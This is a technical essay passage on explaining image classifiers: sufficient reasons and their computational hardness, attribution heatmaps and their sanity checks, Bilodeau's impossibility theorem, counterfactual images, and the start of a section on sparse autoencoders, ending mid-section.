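Wolfram saw no mechanism in pictures of these arrays, but somebody else might find one. He did not prove that the arrays are irreducible. For the 50-step goal, he also describes an easily understood solution that uses the second rule at just one carefully chosen position. Random changes normally miss this solution. On a similar goal, he started from a uniform array and made the most helpful change at every step, and the program found an orderly solution. This method is closer to how people train neural networks. Its success suggests that the disorder may come partly from the search method, but the evidence is weak because the same method usually got stuck on the numerical function.

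His result for a logical function with three inputs is harder to answer. He constructed an array by hand from the function's formula. Anyone could follow how it worked, but it was considerably larger than the arrays that the random search had found. If this is typical, an understandable account of a network might have to be longer than the network itself.

However, Wolfram holds that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", where simple laws apply, much as a gas has a pressure although its molecules move chaotically. He doubts that such pockets in a network will necessarily help people understand how it processes information. Some do help, since people understood InceptionV1's curve detectors well enough to rebuild them. Image classifiers may contain more such pockets than Wolfram's arrays do, because photographs contain many curves, while nothing about the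 arrays' task of producing a pattern that dies out after 50 steps favours an orderly solution. Wolfram could fairly reply that the clearest example comes from an early layer.

### One run and the whole network

A single run of a network might have a short description even if the network itself does not. If a telephone directory gives a million people random numbers, nobody can shorten it much, by the counting argument, but one line explains why it gives a particular number for a particular person. Similarly, if a network stores many separate facts about the world, as Lillicrap and Kording believe, it may need very few of them, and none about balloons, to recognise a dog in a photograph.

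If a network consists of weighted sums and ReLUs, its computation on a single photograph always has a shorter description, in a limited sense. The photograph determines which ReLUs output zero, and with those fixed, the layers reduce to a single weighted sum. The margin is then exactly a constant plus the sum of each pixel value times its slope. This description takes 150,529 numbers, compared with about 25 million weights in the 50-layer ResNet. It holds only for pictures that switch on the same units, and it is still unreadable.

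Whether a trained network has a short, readable description depends on how it stores what it has learned. InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over units that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping it separate like an entry in a directory, and Lillicrap and Kording describe learned information as distributed over the weights. Recognising a single photograph could therefore involve a large share of the network. Researchers can test this by searching for the circuit that produces the photograph's label.

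Many small contributions may also decide a narrow margin. Here is an invented example with two photographs, in which 1,005 contributions add up to the margin of "dog" over "wolf":

| | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 5 large contributions, total | +3.0 | +0.9 |
| 450 contributions of +0.01 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| 550 contributions of −0.01 | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| Margin of "dog" over "wolf" | +2.0 | −0.1 |

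For the first photograph, the five large contributions explain the label well. They overstate the margin by 1.0, but the label is "dog" with or without the small contributions. For the second, the same kind of explanation predicts "dog", but the network's label is "wolf". Adding the most important small contributions doesn't help much. It would take 91 of the negative ones to bring +0.9 below zero, and we would have no reason to choose those 91 over any others, or to ignore the 450 positive ones.

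The second photograph could still have a short explanation if the small contributions had a common source. If most of the 550 came from patches of snow, "because of the snow" might cover them, but no short explanation would be faithful if they came from hundreds of unrelated details. So the length of an explanation depends partly on the vocabulary available for it. Nobody can say how many real photographs resemble the second one without measuring.

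Wolfram's claim threatens explanations of single runs more directly than Lillicrap and Kording's, because irreducibility is a property of runs. But an explanation of a label comes after the network has computed it, so the explanation doesn't have to be a shortcut to the result. Even if the run is irreducible, an investigator can show that the dog's collar made the difference by covering it, running the network again and seeing the label change.

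### Sufficient reasons

Computer scientists have formalised the idea of a short explanation for one input. A sufficient reason is a set of parts of the input whose values determine the label, whatever values the other parts take. Let x be the input, f(x) its label and S a set of parts. Then S is a sufficient reason if f(z) = f(x) for every possible input z that agrees with x on S.

Suppose a program labels an animal "cat" if it has at least two of pointed ears, whiskers and a long tail. For an animal with all three, the ears and whiskers are a sufficient reason, because the label stays the same with or without the tail. The other two pairs are also sufficient reasons, so an input can have several smallest sufficient reasons. The whole input is always a sufficient reason but a useless one, so researchers look for small ones.

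When the parts contribute independently, the smallest reason is easy to find. Suppose a picture has ten patches, and that changing them could lower the margin by at most 0.05 each for six patches and by 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2 for the others. If the margin is 0.8, the first seven patches can be left free, since together they could lower it by only 0.5. Freeing the eighth would raise the possible loss to 1.0, so the smallest reason has three patches. A narrower margin makes the explanation of a similar picture longer. If the margin is 0.12, only two patches can be left free, so the smallest reason has eight.

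In a network with several layers, the effect of one part depends on the others. Barceló, Monet and colleagues proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) how much harder this makes the search. Their results apply to programs that take inputs of zeros and ones and choose between two labels. In the table, "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

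| Question | Single-layer network | Decision tree | Multilayer ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k parts? | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. Checking whether a proposed reason is sufficient is in coNP because a single way of filling in the other parts that changes the label proves that it isn't. Proving that the reason is sufficient may require trying an enormous number of fillings.

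The class Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP. Finding a small sufficient reason belongs there because it involves two nested searches, one for a set of parts and one through every filling of the rest to check that the label stays the same. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class. On the standard assumption that these classes differ, no fast method can find a small sufficient reason for every multilayer network, even if at each step it could consult a device that solves NP problems instantly.

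The problem is hard even for networks with only a few layers. People regard decision trees as easy to interpret, yet finding the smallest sufficient reason for a tree's label is NP-complete. Anyone can still read off the questions and answers on the path to that label, and those answers always form a sufficient reason. An explanation can therefore be valid and fairly short without being the shortest.

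Later work looked for easier versions of the problem. One version requires only that the label survive with high probability, say 95%, when the other parts of the image are replaced with parts of other images. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) showed that finding the smallest such reason is still hard for a single input to a neural network. Unless P = NP, no fast method can even guarantee a reason within any fixed multiple of the smallest size. One difficulty is that fixing more of the image can make the label less likely to survive. A dog's muzzle might keep the label "dog" in 96% of replacements, while the muzzle and a patch of snow keep it in only 80%. A program that removes one part at a time can therefore stop too early, when it could still have removed two parts together.

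Bassan and colleagues also found fast methods for what they call global reasons. A global reason is a single set of input positions, such as the pixels in the middle of the frame, that is enough to preserve the labels on average over a dataset. It doesn't explain a category, since it doesn't identify what in those positions makes the network label a picture as a dog.

Another approach is to restrict the network. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose score is a sum of separate functions. If each function depends on one part of the input, the number of checks needed to find the smallest sufficient reason grows only in proportion to the number of parts. If each function may depend on several parts, the problem is as hard as for networks in general, even when the number of parts per function has a fixed limit. The paper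 recovers an efficient search by using a stricter definition, in which each function may fill in the free parts differently and the total possible loss must not exceed the margin. Every set that meets this definition is also an ordinary sufficient reason, but it may not be the smallest.

Most methods for neural networks settle for a set of picture parts from which no more can be removed. They start with every part fixed, then allow the parts to vary one by one, fixing a part again if the label could change. The result can depend heavily on the order in which the parts are tested. The process also takes one check per part. At one minute per check, testing every pixel in a 224 by 224 picture would take 50,176 minutes, or about 35 days, while testing 196 patches would take just over three hours. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes how to speed up the checks by merging units that behave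 similarly. The smaller network gives a range guaranteed to contain the original network's output, so if the label cannot change anywhere in that range, it cannot change in the original either.

### What hardness means for an ordinary photograph

The hardness results apply to the worst cases as networks grow, so any fast method must restrict the networks, weaken the definition, give up on finding the smallest set, or sometimes fail.

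The proofs use networks that imitate logical formulas, and a network trained on photographs may be nothing like them. The hardness results therefore do not imply that a photograph of a dog is one of the worst cases. Programs often solve large practical examples of NP-complete problems, such as timetables, but this doesn't show that photographs are easy. Barceló and colleagues name the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work, and they don't claim that computational difficulty is the right measure of how interpretable a model is.

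How hard a sufficient reason is to find also has no direct bearing on its length. A photograph might have a sufficient reason of five patches that no computer could find in a century. Conversely, suppose a program labels black-and-white pictures by whether the number of black pixels is odd. Changing any one pixel changes the label, so the only sufficient reason is the whole picture, and no search is needed to find it.

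For real photographs, the definition may be a bigger problem than the search. "Whatever the other parts are" includes values chosen to fool the network. Suppose the invented dog photograph, with its margin of 0.8 and 150,528 pixel values, has slopes that are all exactly 0.01 in size. Even if the free values may change by only 1/255, each can lower the margin by about 0.00004, so no more than about 20,400 can be free. A sufficient reason would have to fix the other 86% of the picture. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, so the label would almost certainly stay the same with nothing fixed. The reason for the same label can therefore be very long or empty, depending on which changes the definition allows.

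## Explanations that point to parts of the image or change it

Attribution methods, like sufficient reasons, depend on which changes to the picture one considers. An attribution divides a network's score for a class among a picture's pixels or regions, usually as a heatmap. To work out how much a dog's ear contributed, one must compare the picture with something else, such as the same picture with a slightly brighter ear, the same picture with a grey square over the ear, or no picture at all. The main methods make different comparisons, so they can produce different heatmaps for the same network and picture.

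### Slopes

The simplest method uses the same slopes that explain adversarial examples. Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman proposed it in 2013. One backward pass through the network gives the slope of the dog logit for each of the 150,528 numbers in the photograph, and the heatmap shows the largest of each pixel's three slopes, ignoring signs:

attribution of a pixel = largest |slope of the class's logit| among its red, green and blue values

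A slope measures the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, which may be very different from how much the pixel contributed. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, point out that if a classifier were a single weighted sum, its slopes would be its weights, and every photograph would get the same heatmap. The gradient × input method avoids this by multiplying each slope by the pixel's value, but it always gives black pixels a score of zero.

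Heatmaps of gradients tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added. Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero whenever the backward pass goes through a ReLU, which produces crisp drawings of the object.

### Covering parts of the picture

Occlusion makes a larger change. A program slides a grey square across the photograph and records how far the score falls at each position:

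attribution of a region = score of the picture − score with the region covered

Occlusion runs the network again for each position of the patch that covers part of the image. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took 11 seconds per picture on average, compared with about 0.03 seconds for slopes (gradients).

A grey square doesn't simply remove information, because it also adds four straight edges and a flat grey surface. Fong and Vedaldi compared a constant colour, random noise and blur as ways to delete a region. They also replaced the sliding square with a search for the smallest region whose deletion makes the score collapse. The search adjusts a mask, which sets how strongly to delete each pixel, to minimise

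λ × (total amount deleted) + (score after deletion)

where λ sets the price of deleting more. A reversed version of the search looks for the smallest region that preserves the score when the program deletes everything else. This region is roughly a sufficient reason, except that the program tries only one filling for the rest of the picture.

For a photograph of a Pekinese, the search found that deleting the face was enough. For a truck, a rival method had highlighted the rear bumper, but covering the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. Without further restrictions, the search often found something close to an adversarial example. In one photograph, it produced sharp artificial patterns in the sky instead of deleting the pole that the network had recognised. Fong and Vedaldi reduced this problem by requiring smooth, coarse masks that still worked when shifted by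 a few pixels. These requirements make the explanations more natural but rule out any that do depend on fine detail.

Two other methods hide many regions at once. RISE, from 2018, hides random parts of the picture thousands of times and gives each pixel the average score of the versions in which it was visible. LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, hides random combinations of regions and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores, using each region's weight as its attribution.

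### Class activation maps

In a ResNet, a logit divides exactly among positions in the picture. The network averages its final maps over a 7 by 7 grid before weighting them, but the order makes no difference, so, apart from a constant, the dog logit is the sum of 49 contributions:

contribution of a position = (1/49) × sum over all maps of (dog weight × activation at that position)

Bolei Zhou and colleagues published this method, class activation mapping, in 2015. Grad-CAM extends it to networks with a different last stage. It replaces each map's weight with the average slope of the logit with respect to that map and sets negative totals to zero. For a ResNet, the result is the original class activation map without its negative parts.

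By the last layer, each activation in the grid can depend on most of the image, not just the patch beneath it. A cell over a dog's head may therefore be bright partly because of the collar.

The usual heatmap also covers only one logit. In the invented husky example, the fur would be the brightest region, although the collar decided between "dog" and "wolf". Using the dog weight minus the wolf weight in the formula would highlight the collar instead. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022), in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, sort heatmaps by whether they address "Why P?", "What if not P?" or "Why P, rather than Q?". In one of their examples, the heatmap for "spoonbill" highlights the bird's head and body, while the one for "spoonbill rather than flamingo" highlights the neck. They describe the second as showing that the neck lacks a flamingo's S-shape, but the highlighting shows only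 where the neck is, so a viewer has to know already that a flamingo's neck is S-shaped.

### Baselines

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced Integrated Gradients in 2017. It compares the photograph with a baseline, a reference input such as a black image. A program fades from the baseline to the photograph in small steps and finds the slopes at each one:

attribution of a value = (value in the photograph − value in the baseline) × average slope for that value along the way

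The attributions add up to the photograph's score minus the baseline's score. This property is called completeness.

No baseline is neutral. With a black baseline, the fur of a completely black cat gets zero, however much the network relies on it, because the first factor in the formula is zero. With a white baseline, the same fur could get a large share. The network also gives a black image a label, as it does any other image.

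Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing the earnings of a team among its members. Applied to a picture, the method adds the parts to the baseline one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the score rises when each part arrives. If there are p parts, and v(S) is the score when only the parts in the set S are present, then

attribution of part j = sum over all sets S without j of [|S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! ÷ p!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

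The factorial term is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before j. A picture cut into 196 patches has 2¹⁹⁶ (about 10⁵⁹) sets of patches, so programs estimate the values from a sample. The best-known version, SHAP, often fills in missing parts from a range of training examples instead of a single baseline.

### An ear and a tail

A small example shows how far these methods can disagree. Suppose a network's score for "dog" is

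score = x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂

where x₁ is 1 if an ear is present and 0 if not, and x₂ is the same for a tail. Values in between stand for a faded ear or tail. Either part alone gives a score of 1, and so do both together. In this photograph, both are present.

| Calculation | Ear | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values, baseline 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
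| RISE, each part visible half the time | 1 | 1 |

The slope for the ear is 1 − x₂, which is 0 when the tail is present. Covering the ear leaves the score at 1, so occlusion also gives 0. Integrated Gradients fades both parts in together from 0 to 1, so the slope for the ear falls steadily from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5. For Shapley values, the ear raises the score by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, which also averages 0.5. RISE gives the ear 1, because the score is always 1 when the ear is visible. But it would also give 0.75 to an empty patch of background, because three of the four combinations of ear and tail score 1. RISE's values are therefore meaningful only relative to one another.

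All of these calculations are correct, but they measure different quantities. Slopes and occlusion measure what happens if one part changes while the other stays. The two methods that give 0.5 take the difference in score between this photograph and one with neither part, and divide it between the ear and the tail. It would be a mistake to read 0.5 as meaning that covering the ear would halve the score, or to read the zeros as meaning that the network ignores ears and tails. Either part alone is enough for the network to give the label, and a single number per part cannot express this.

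The attributions also depend on the baseline. If it contains an ear and a tail at half strength, its score is already 0.75, and Integrated Gradients gives each part only 0.125.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show why methods still often agree. They consider methods that are complete, give zero to inputs that never affect the score, and, for a sum of models, give the sum of the models' attributions. If the model is smooth, every such method gives each input the slope of the score for that input times the input's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. The remainder can be larger when the score curves more sharply. When the score is nearly a weighted sum of the inputs, the remainder is small and the methods agree. In the ear-and-tail example, the slopes are zero at the photograph, so each 0.5 comes entirely from the remainder.

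Another dispute is about whether an explanation should describe the network or the world. Suppose a network judges coat colour by subtracting the brightness of a wall from the brightness of the fur, which cancels out the lighting. If the fur is 0.8 and the wall is 0.5, the score is 0.3, and with a baseline of zero the wall's contribution is −0.5. The wall's brightness has no statistical connection with the coat's colour. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises slopes, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values, LIME and counterfactual explanations for giving weight to inputs like this wall. This is a fault if the aim is to learn which parts of a photograph indicate coat colour, but an explanation of why the network gave its score should include the wall, since painting it white would change the score.

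### Randomised weights

A heatmap that explains a network's label should change if the network does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output and working backwards. On Inception-v3, the heatmaps from slopes and Grad-CAM changed. Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same heatmap of a bird even when every weight was random. Its heatmaps also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network.

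In the Integrated Gradients heatmap, the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the label became unrelated to the original almost at once. The bird stays visible because the method multiplies slopes by pixel values. Anyone who judged the heatmap by eye could easily have missed the change in the pattern.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks had learned nothing general about what a handwritten zero looks like, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

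Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images partly explained the results. If a picture shows one object in the middle, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so an accurate method would give similar heatmaps for both. They built tasks in which they knew what the heatmap should show. For example, they joined a photograph of an espresso to one of a baboon and trained a network to name only the espresso. Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network, but both halves for a random one.

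So Guided Backpropagation does depend on the weights in some cases, but nobody could tell from its heatmap of the bird whether the network had learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more generally that passing the test means little, because a method can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise treats the test as necessary but not sufficient.

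Recent work also shows that the result depends on how researchers measure similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised the weights of a vision transformer for medical images. One kind of heatmap still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, where 1 means identical proportions. But the brightest tenth of the patches overlapped by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth heatmaps without negative values. For example, heatmaps with the values (1.2, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1.2) highlight opposite ends of a picture but have a cosine similarity of 0.99. *Playing the network backward* (2026) avoids another common measure, structural similarity, because traces of the input image can keep it high even after the weights are randomised.

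### Tests on transformers

Researchers developed most of these methods for convolutional networks, and their strengths transfer poorly to newer designs. Nishankar, Pathirana and their co-authors compared 13 methods on ResNet-50 and seven transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined the objects. They ranked the methods on each network by how often the brightest pixel in a method's heatmap fell within a box around the object. The average correlation between the networks' rankings was 0.35 (identical rankings would give 1). It was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a form of attention that needs less computation.

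The table shows the results for Grad-CAM. The last column gives the share of the heatmap's total brightness inside the object's exact outline.

| Network | Brightest pixel in the box | Brightness within the outline |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Chance | 0.61 | 0.18 |

A perfect score in the middle column is less impressive than it looks, because the boxes are large and usually central. For MaxViT-S, 40% of the brightness lay outside the object. A later paper, *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), reports that a fixed bright blob in the centre, the same for every photograph, also does extremely well at putting the brightest pixel inside the box.

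Even the stricter measure does not test faithfulness, because it gives higher scores to heatmaps that highlight the object, while a network may rely on the background. If snow provides most of a network's margin for "wolf", a faithful heatmap should highlight the snow, but it would get a low score. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses measures of this kind to reach the conclusion in its title, so the same caution applies to it.

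Testing faithfulness requires changing the picture and running the network again. One common test, faithfulness correlation, alters random sets of pixels and checks whether the network's score falls further when their attributions are larger. In the comparison of 13 methods, the average correlation for every method on every network lay between −0.072 and 0.085, where 0 means no relation. The test could not distinguish the methods statistically. Each alteration affected only 224 input values, a tiny part of the picture, and the researchers caution that other settings might give clearer results.

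Removing whole patches does distinguish methods. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) deleted the 196 patches of each picture one at a time, either from the most important to the least, as the method being tested ranked them, or in the opposite order. A method's score is the difference between the network's average performance under the two orders. On ImageNet, BiCAM, the paper's own method, scored 0.548 − 0.165 = 0.38. Attention rollout, which combines the attention proportions of all the layers, scored 0.27. BiCAM's ranking was therefore strongly related to how much the network relied on each patch. But a photograph with half its patches blacked out is unlike anything in ordinary training sets, so the black squares themselves may cause some of the drop in performance.

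HiLRP instead starts with the logit and divides it backwards, layer by layer, using rules that keep the total the same. Earlier methods of this type had no rules for some operations in newer transformers. When researchers applied these methods anyway, the total could shrink to zero or grow several times too large, even though the heatmap still highlighted the object. HiLRP fixes this problem for most of the designs tested, and on EfficientViT it put the brightest pixel on the object 97% of the time. A correct total helps check the arithmetic but doesn't show that the division is right. In the ear-and-tail example, a division of 0.9 and 0.1 would also add up to 1.

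### What people learn from heatmaps

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin published a photograph of a husky with two heatmaps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The heatmaps look almost identical. The network's scores for both labels depend on the same part of the picture but in different ways, and a heatmap shows only which part. If a person can't tell which label a heatmap was drawn for, it has not explained that label. Subtracting one label's logit from the other's before drawing the heatmap would help, but it would still not show what about the husky's face counted against "flute".

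Some studies have tested whether heatmaps help people. The most encouraging result came from the inventors of LIME, who deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. They showed 27 graduate students some of its answers, including mistakes. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, only three still trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow.

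Predicting a network's answers to new pictures is harder, and it is closer to the what-if test of understanding. Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues reported in 2020 that people predicted a classifier's answers correctly 61% of the time with heatmaps and 55% without. In a much larger 2022 study by Julien Colin and colleagues, 1,150 participants had to learn to predict the answers of several image classifiers. Heatmaps helped when a network told huskies from wolves by the background, but none of the explanation methods tested helped with a network trained on ImageNet.

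The difference probably depends on what the viewer needs to find out. If the question is what the bad classifier was using, "the snow" is a complete answer, and a heatmap can give it by highlighting the snow. But when two classes differ in the shape of the muzzle, a bright patch over the muzzle looks the same for both and doesn't show how the shapes differ.

Heatmaps can also do harm. In a 2021 study by Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen, people worked with a network to identify dog breeds, and the teams given heatmaps did worse than the network alone. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in 2022 that explanations, including Grad-CAM heatmaps, made people more inclined to believe a network's answer even when it was wrong.

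### Bilodeau's theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved that two of the most respected methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, have a limit that no user can get around. The failures described above might still be the fault of particular methods or careless users.

The theorem is about using an attribution to infer how the score would respond if one input changed by up to some amount δ. It has three conditions:

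1. The method is complete. It is also linear, meaning that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.
2. The input can vary continuously within δ of its present value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that range.
3. The possible models include ones that behave in any way the user wants to test within the range, and that consist of straight pieces outside it. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition for any behaviour made of straight pieces.

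Now take any two behaviours, such as "the score rises as this pixel gets brighter" and "the score falls", and any rule for choosing between them that uses only the attributions. The theorem states that, in the worst case,

chance of a correct answer when the score rises + chance of a correct answer when it falls ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already achieves a total of 1.

The proof constructs models that differ in the way the user wants to detect but have the same attribution. In this invented example, a patch has a brightness of 0.8 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. The table shows how much the patch adds to the score in three networks.

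| Brightness of the patch | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 (photograph) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Because of linearity, the attribution depends only on the patch's own function. Because of completeness, it must equal that function's value at 0.8 minus its value at 0, which is 0.5 in all three networks. Yet brightening the patch slightly would raise the score in A, lower it in B and leave it unchanged in C. If a rule responds to an attribution of 0.5 by choosing "rises" with probability q, it is right about A with probability q and about B with probability 1 − q, and these always add up to 1. Changing the networks' behaviour between 0 and 0.7 could produce any other attribution.

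The theorem covers every network of a given kind, including very strange ones. Trained networks might be more regular, so attributions might be informative about them even if they aren't in general. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested small convolutional networks trained on digits, clothing and objects. They tried to infer from each pixel's attribution whether brightening the pixel would raise the score, and whether the score was sensitive to the pixel at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing, as did slopes, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. Single pixels are a severe test, however, since few people want to know the effect of making one pixel 10% brighter. The theorem also extends to groups of pixels, but the experiments on images don't show how badly the methods do with regions as large as an ear.

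The theorem doesn't rule out every way of predicting how a change to the image will affect the score. If the change is small enough, the slope predicts its effect reliably. If the model is a weighted sum, all the usual methods describe it correctly. The theorem doesn't apply to occlusion, which is not complete, and occlusion does measure the effect of putting a particular cover over a particular region. It is also possible to change the picture and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough runs will settle the question, provided there is a limit on how fast the score can change. In their example, a test using about 20,000 runs detects sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this approach is no use for a whole photograph unless someone can narrow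 down the changes worth trying.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another limit. When two inputs are nearly identical, as neighbouring pixels often are, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. No ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and order every pair. This limit applies to statements about networks in general, but not to explanations of the label one fixed network gave to one photograph, because those have to be faithful to only one model.

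### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a changed version of a picture that gets a different label. If a network labels a photograph of a husky "dog" but labels the same photograph without the collar "wolf", then removing the collar was enough to change the label. The pair helps explain why the network chose "dog" rather than "wolf", and anyone with the network can check the result by running it on both pictures.

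The smallest change that produces a new label is no help, because it is usually an adversarial example. The search has to stay among realistic pictures, and this is the job of a generative model, a network trained to produce them. Many generative models turn a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Let G(z) be the image for the code z, and x the original photograph. A program first finds a code whose image closely matches x, then adjusts the code to minimise

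λ × distance(x, G(z)) + [dog logit of G(z) − wolf logit of G(z)]

until the wolf logit is higher. The first term keeps the result close to the photograph, and the second pushes the margin down. The backward calculation used in training works through both networks, so the program can find out how each number in the code affects the margin.

In 2021, Oran Lang and colleagues used an image generator to explain a classifier that was already trained and whose weights stayed fixed. They included the classifier's outputs in the generator's training so that the generator's codes would capture whatever affected those outputs. They then looked for single numbers in the code that could be adjusted to change the label. For a classifier of cats and dogs, some of these numbers controlled whether the ears were folded, the mouth was open or the pupils were slits. A heatmap could have highlighted the eyes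 without showing that narrower pupils favoured "cat".

Newer methods use diffusion models, which produce pictures by removing noise in many small steps. A program adds some noise to the photograph and runs the model to remove it, nudging the picture at each step towards the new label and back towards the original. The nudges use the classifier's slopes, which can reintroduce adversarial patterns. In 2022, Maximilian Augustin and colleagues built such a method for ImageNet classifiers and restricted the nudges to directions similar to those from a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial changes. This made the changes visible and sensible, but the picture meant to explain the first classifier also depended on the second classifier and the diffusion model.

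Most photographs have many counterfactual images. Suppose the husky's margin over "wolf" is 0.8, and that removing the collar would lower it by 1.0, adding snow by 0.9, lengthening the muzzle by 0.5 and greying the coat by 0.4. Removing the collar or adding snow is enough to change the label, and so is changing the muzzle and coat together. The way a program measures distance determines which of these it finds. If it counts changed pixels, it will probably remove the collar, because snow covers most of the picture. Someone who sees only the picture without the collar may conclude that the collar was the reason for the label, and will then be surprised when a husky with a collar in the snow is labelled "wolf".

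There can be many alternatives. If ten small changes would each lower the margin by 0.2, any five of them would change the label, and there are 252 ways to choose five from ten. Some methods therefore produce several counterfactual images that differ from one another as much as possible. In the ear-and-tail example, changing one part alone cannot bring the score to zero, so a counterfactual image would have to remove both. This correctly shows that each part serves as a backup for the other, but not that either would have been enough.

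The result also depends on the generator's training pictures. If most of the wolves in them stood in snow, the generator may add snow whenever it makes a dog more wolf-like, even if snow doesn't affect the classifier's output. A viewer would naturally assume that the classifier relies on snow. An investigator can check by undoing the changes one at a time. Suppose the generator has added snow and lengthened the muzzle, and the margin has fallen from 0.8 to −0.3. If removing the snow raises it only to −0.2, the longer muzzle caused most of the drop.

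The opposite error, missing a feature the network relies on, is harder to detect. A generator trained without images of photographers' watermarks can't add or remove one convincingly, so its counterfactual images will not show that a network relies on watermarks. The generator can also introduce errors when it copies the original photograph. If its closest match to the husky has a margin of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the copy has lost some of what decided the label before the search begins.

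Of the explanations considered here, only counterfactual images show what about a region mattered as well as where it was. The viewer still has to describe the difference in words and guess how far it applies to other images. Neither counterfactual images nor heatmaps identify which units in the network responded to the collar or the snow, or how those responses affected the logits.

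## Explanations by internal features and circuits

To explain how a husky's collar raised a network's margin for "dog", an investigator has to divide the network into parts that represent something in the picture, then measure how each part changed the logits for that picture.

### Why single units make poor explanations

Units are the obvious parts to use in an explanation, but many respond to several unrelated things. One InceptionV1 unit, for example, responds to both cats and cars. The activation of such a unit doesn't show which of these things caused it.

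When part of a network responds to several things, such as cats and cars, one could explain its response to an image by checking which of them the image contains. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* does this for icons. If part of the network responds to both red things and circles, the method labels it "red" when the icon contains no circle. But the method takes the contents of each icon from a list written by a language model, so it can't name a cue that the list omits. This matters because people often ask for an explanation when they suspect a cue that nobody has listed.

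A combination of units can be clearer than any one of them. Suppose a layer has only two units but has to record three properties, and gives each property its own direction:

| Property | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Round | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Has wheels | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A round object with a strength of 2 produces activations of about −1.0 and 1.73, and an object with wheels produces −1.0 and −1.73, so unit 1 has the same activation for both. We can tell them apart by multiplying the two activations by each property's direction and adding up the products. For the round object, this gives −1.0 for green, 2.0 for round and −1.0 for wheels. The highest score identifies the right property and equals its strength.

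The method works less well when several properties occur together. An object that is both green and round, each with a strength of 2, produces activations of 1.0 and 1.73. The scores are then 1.0 for green, 1.0 for round and −2.0 for wheels, so the method identifies the right properties but at half their strength.

### Rewriting activations as features

In a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns them from the first network's activations. A common version computes

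z = TopK(W₁(x − b)) and x̂ = W₂z + b

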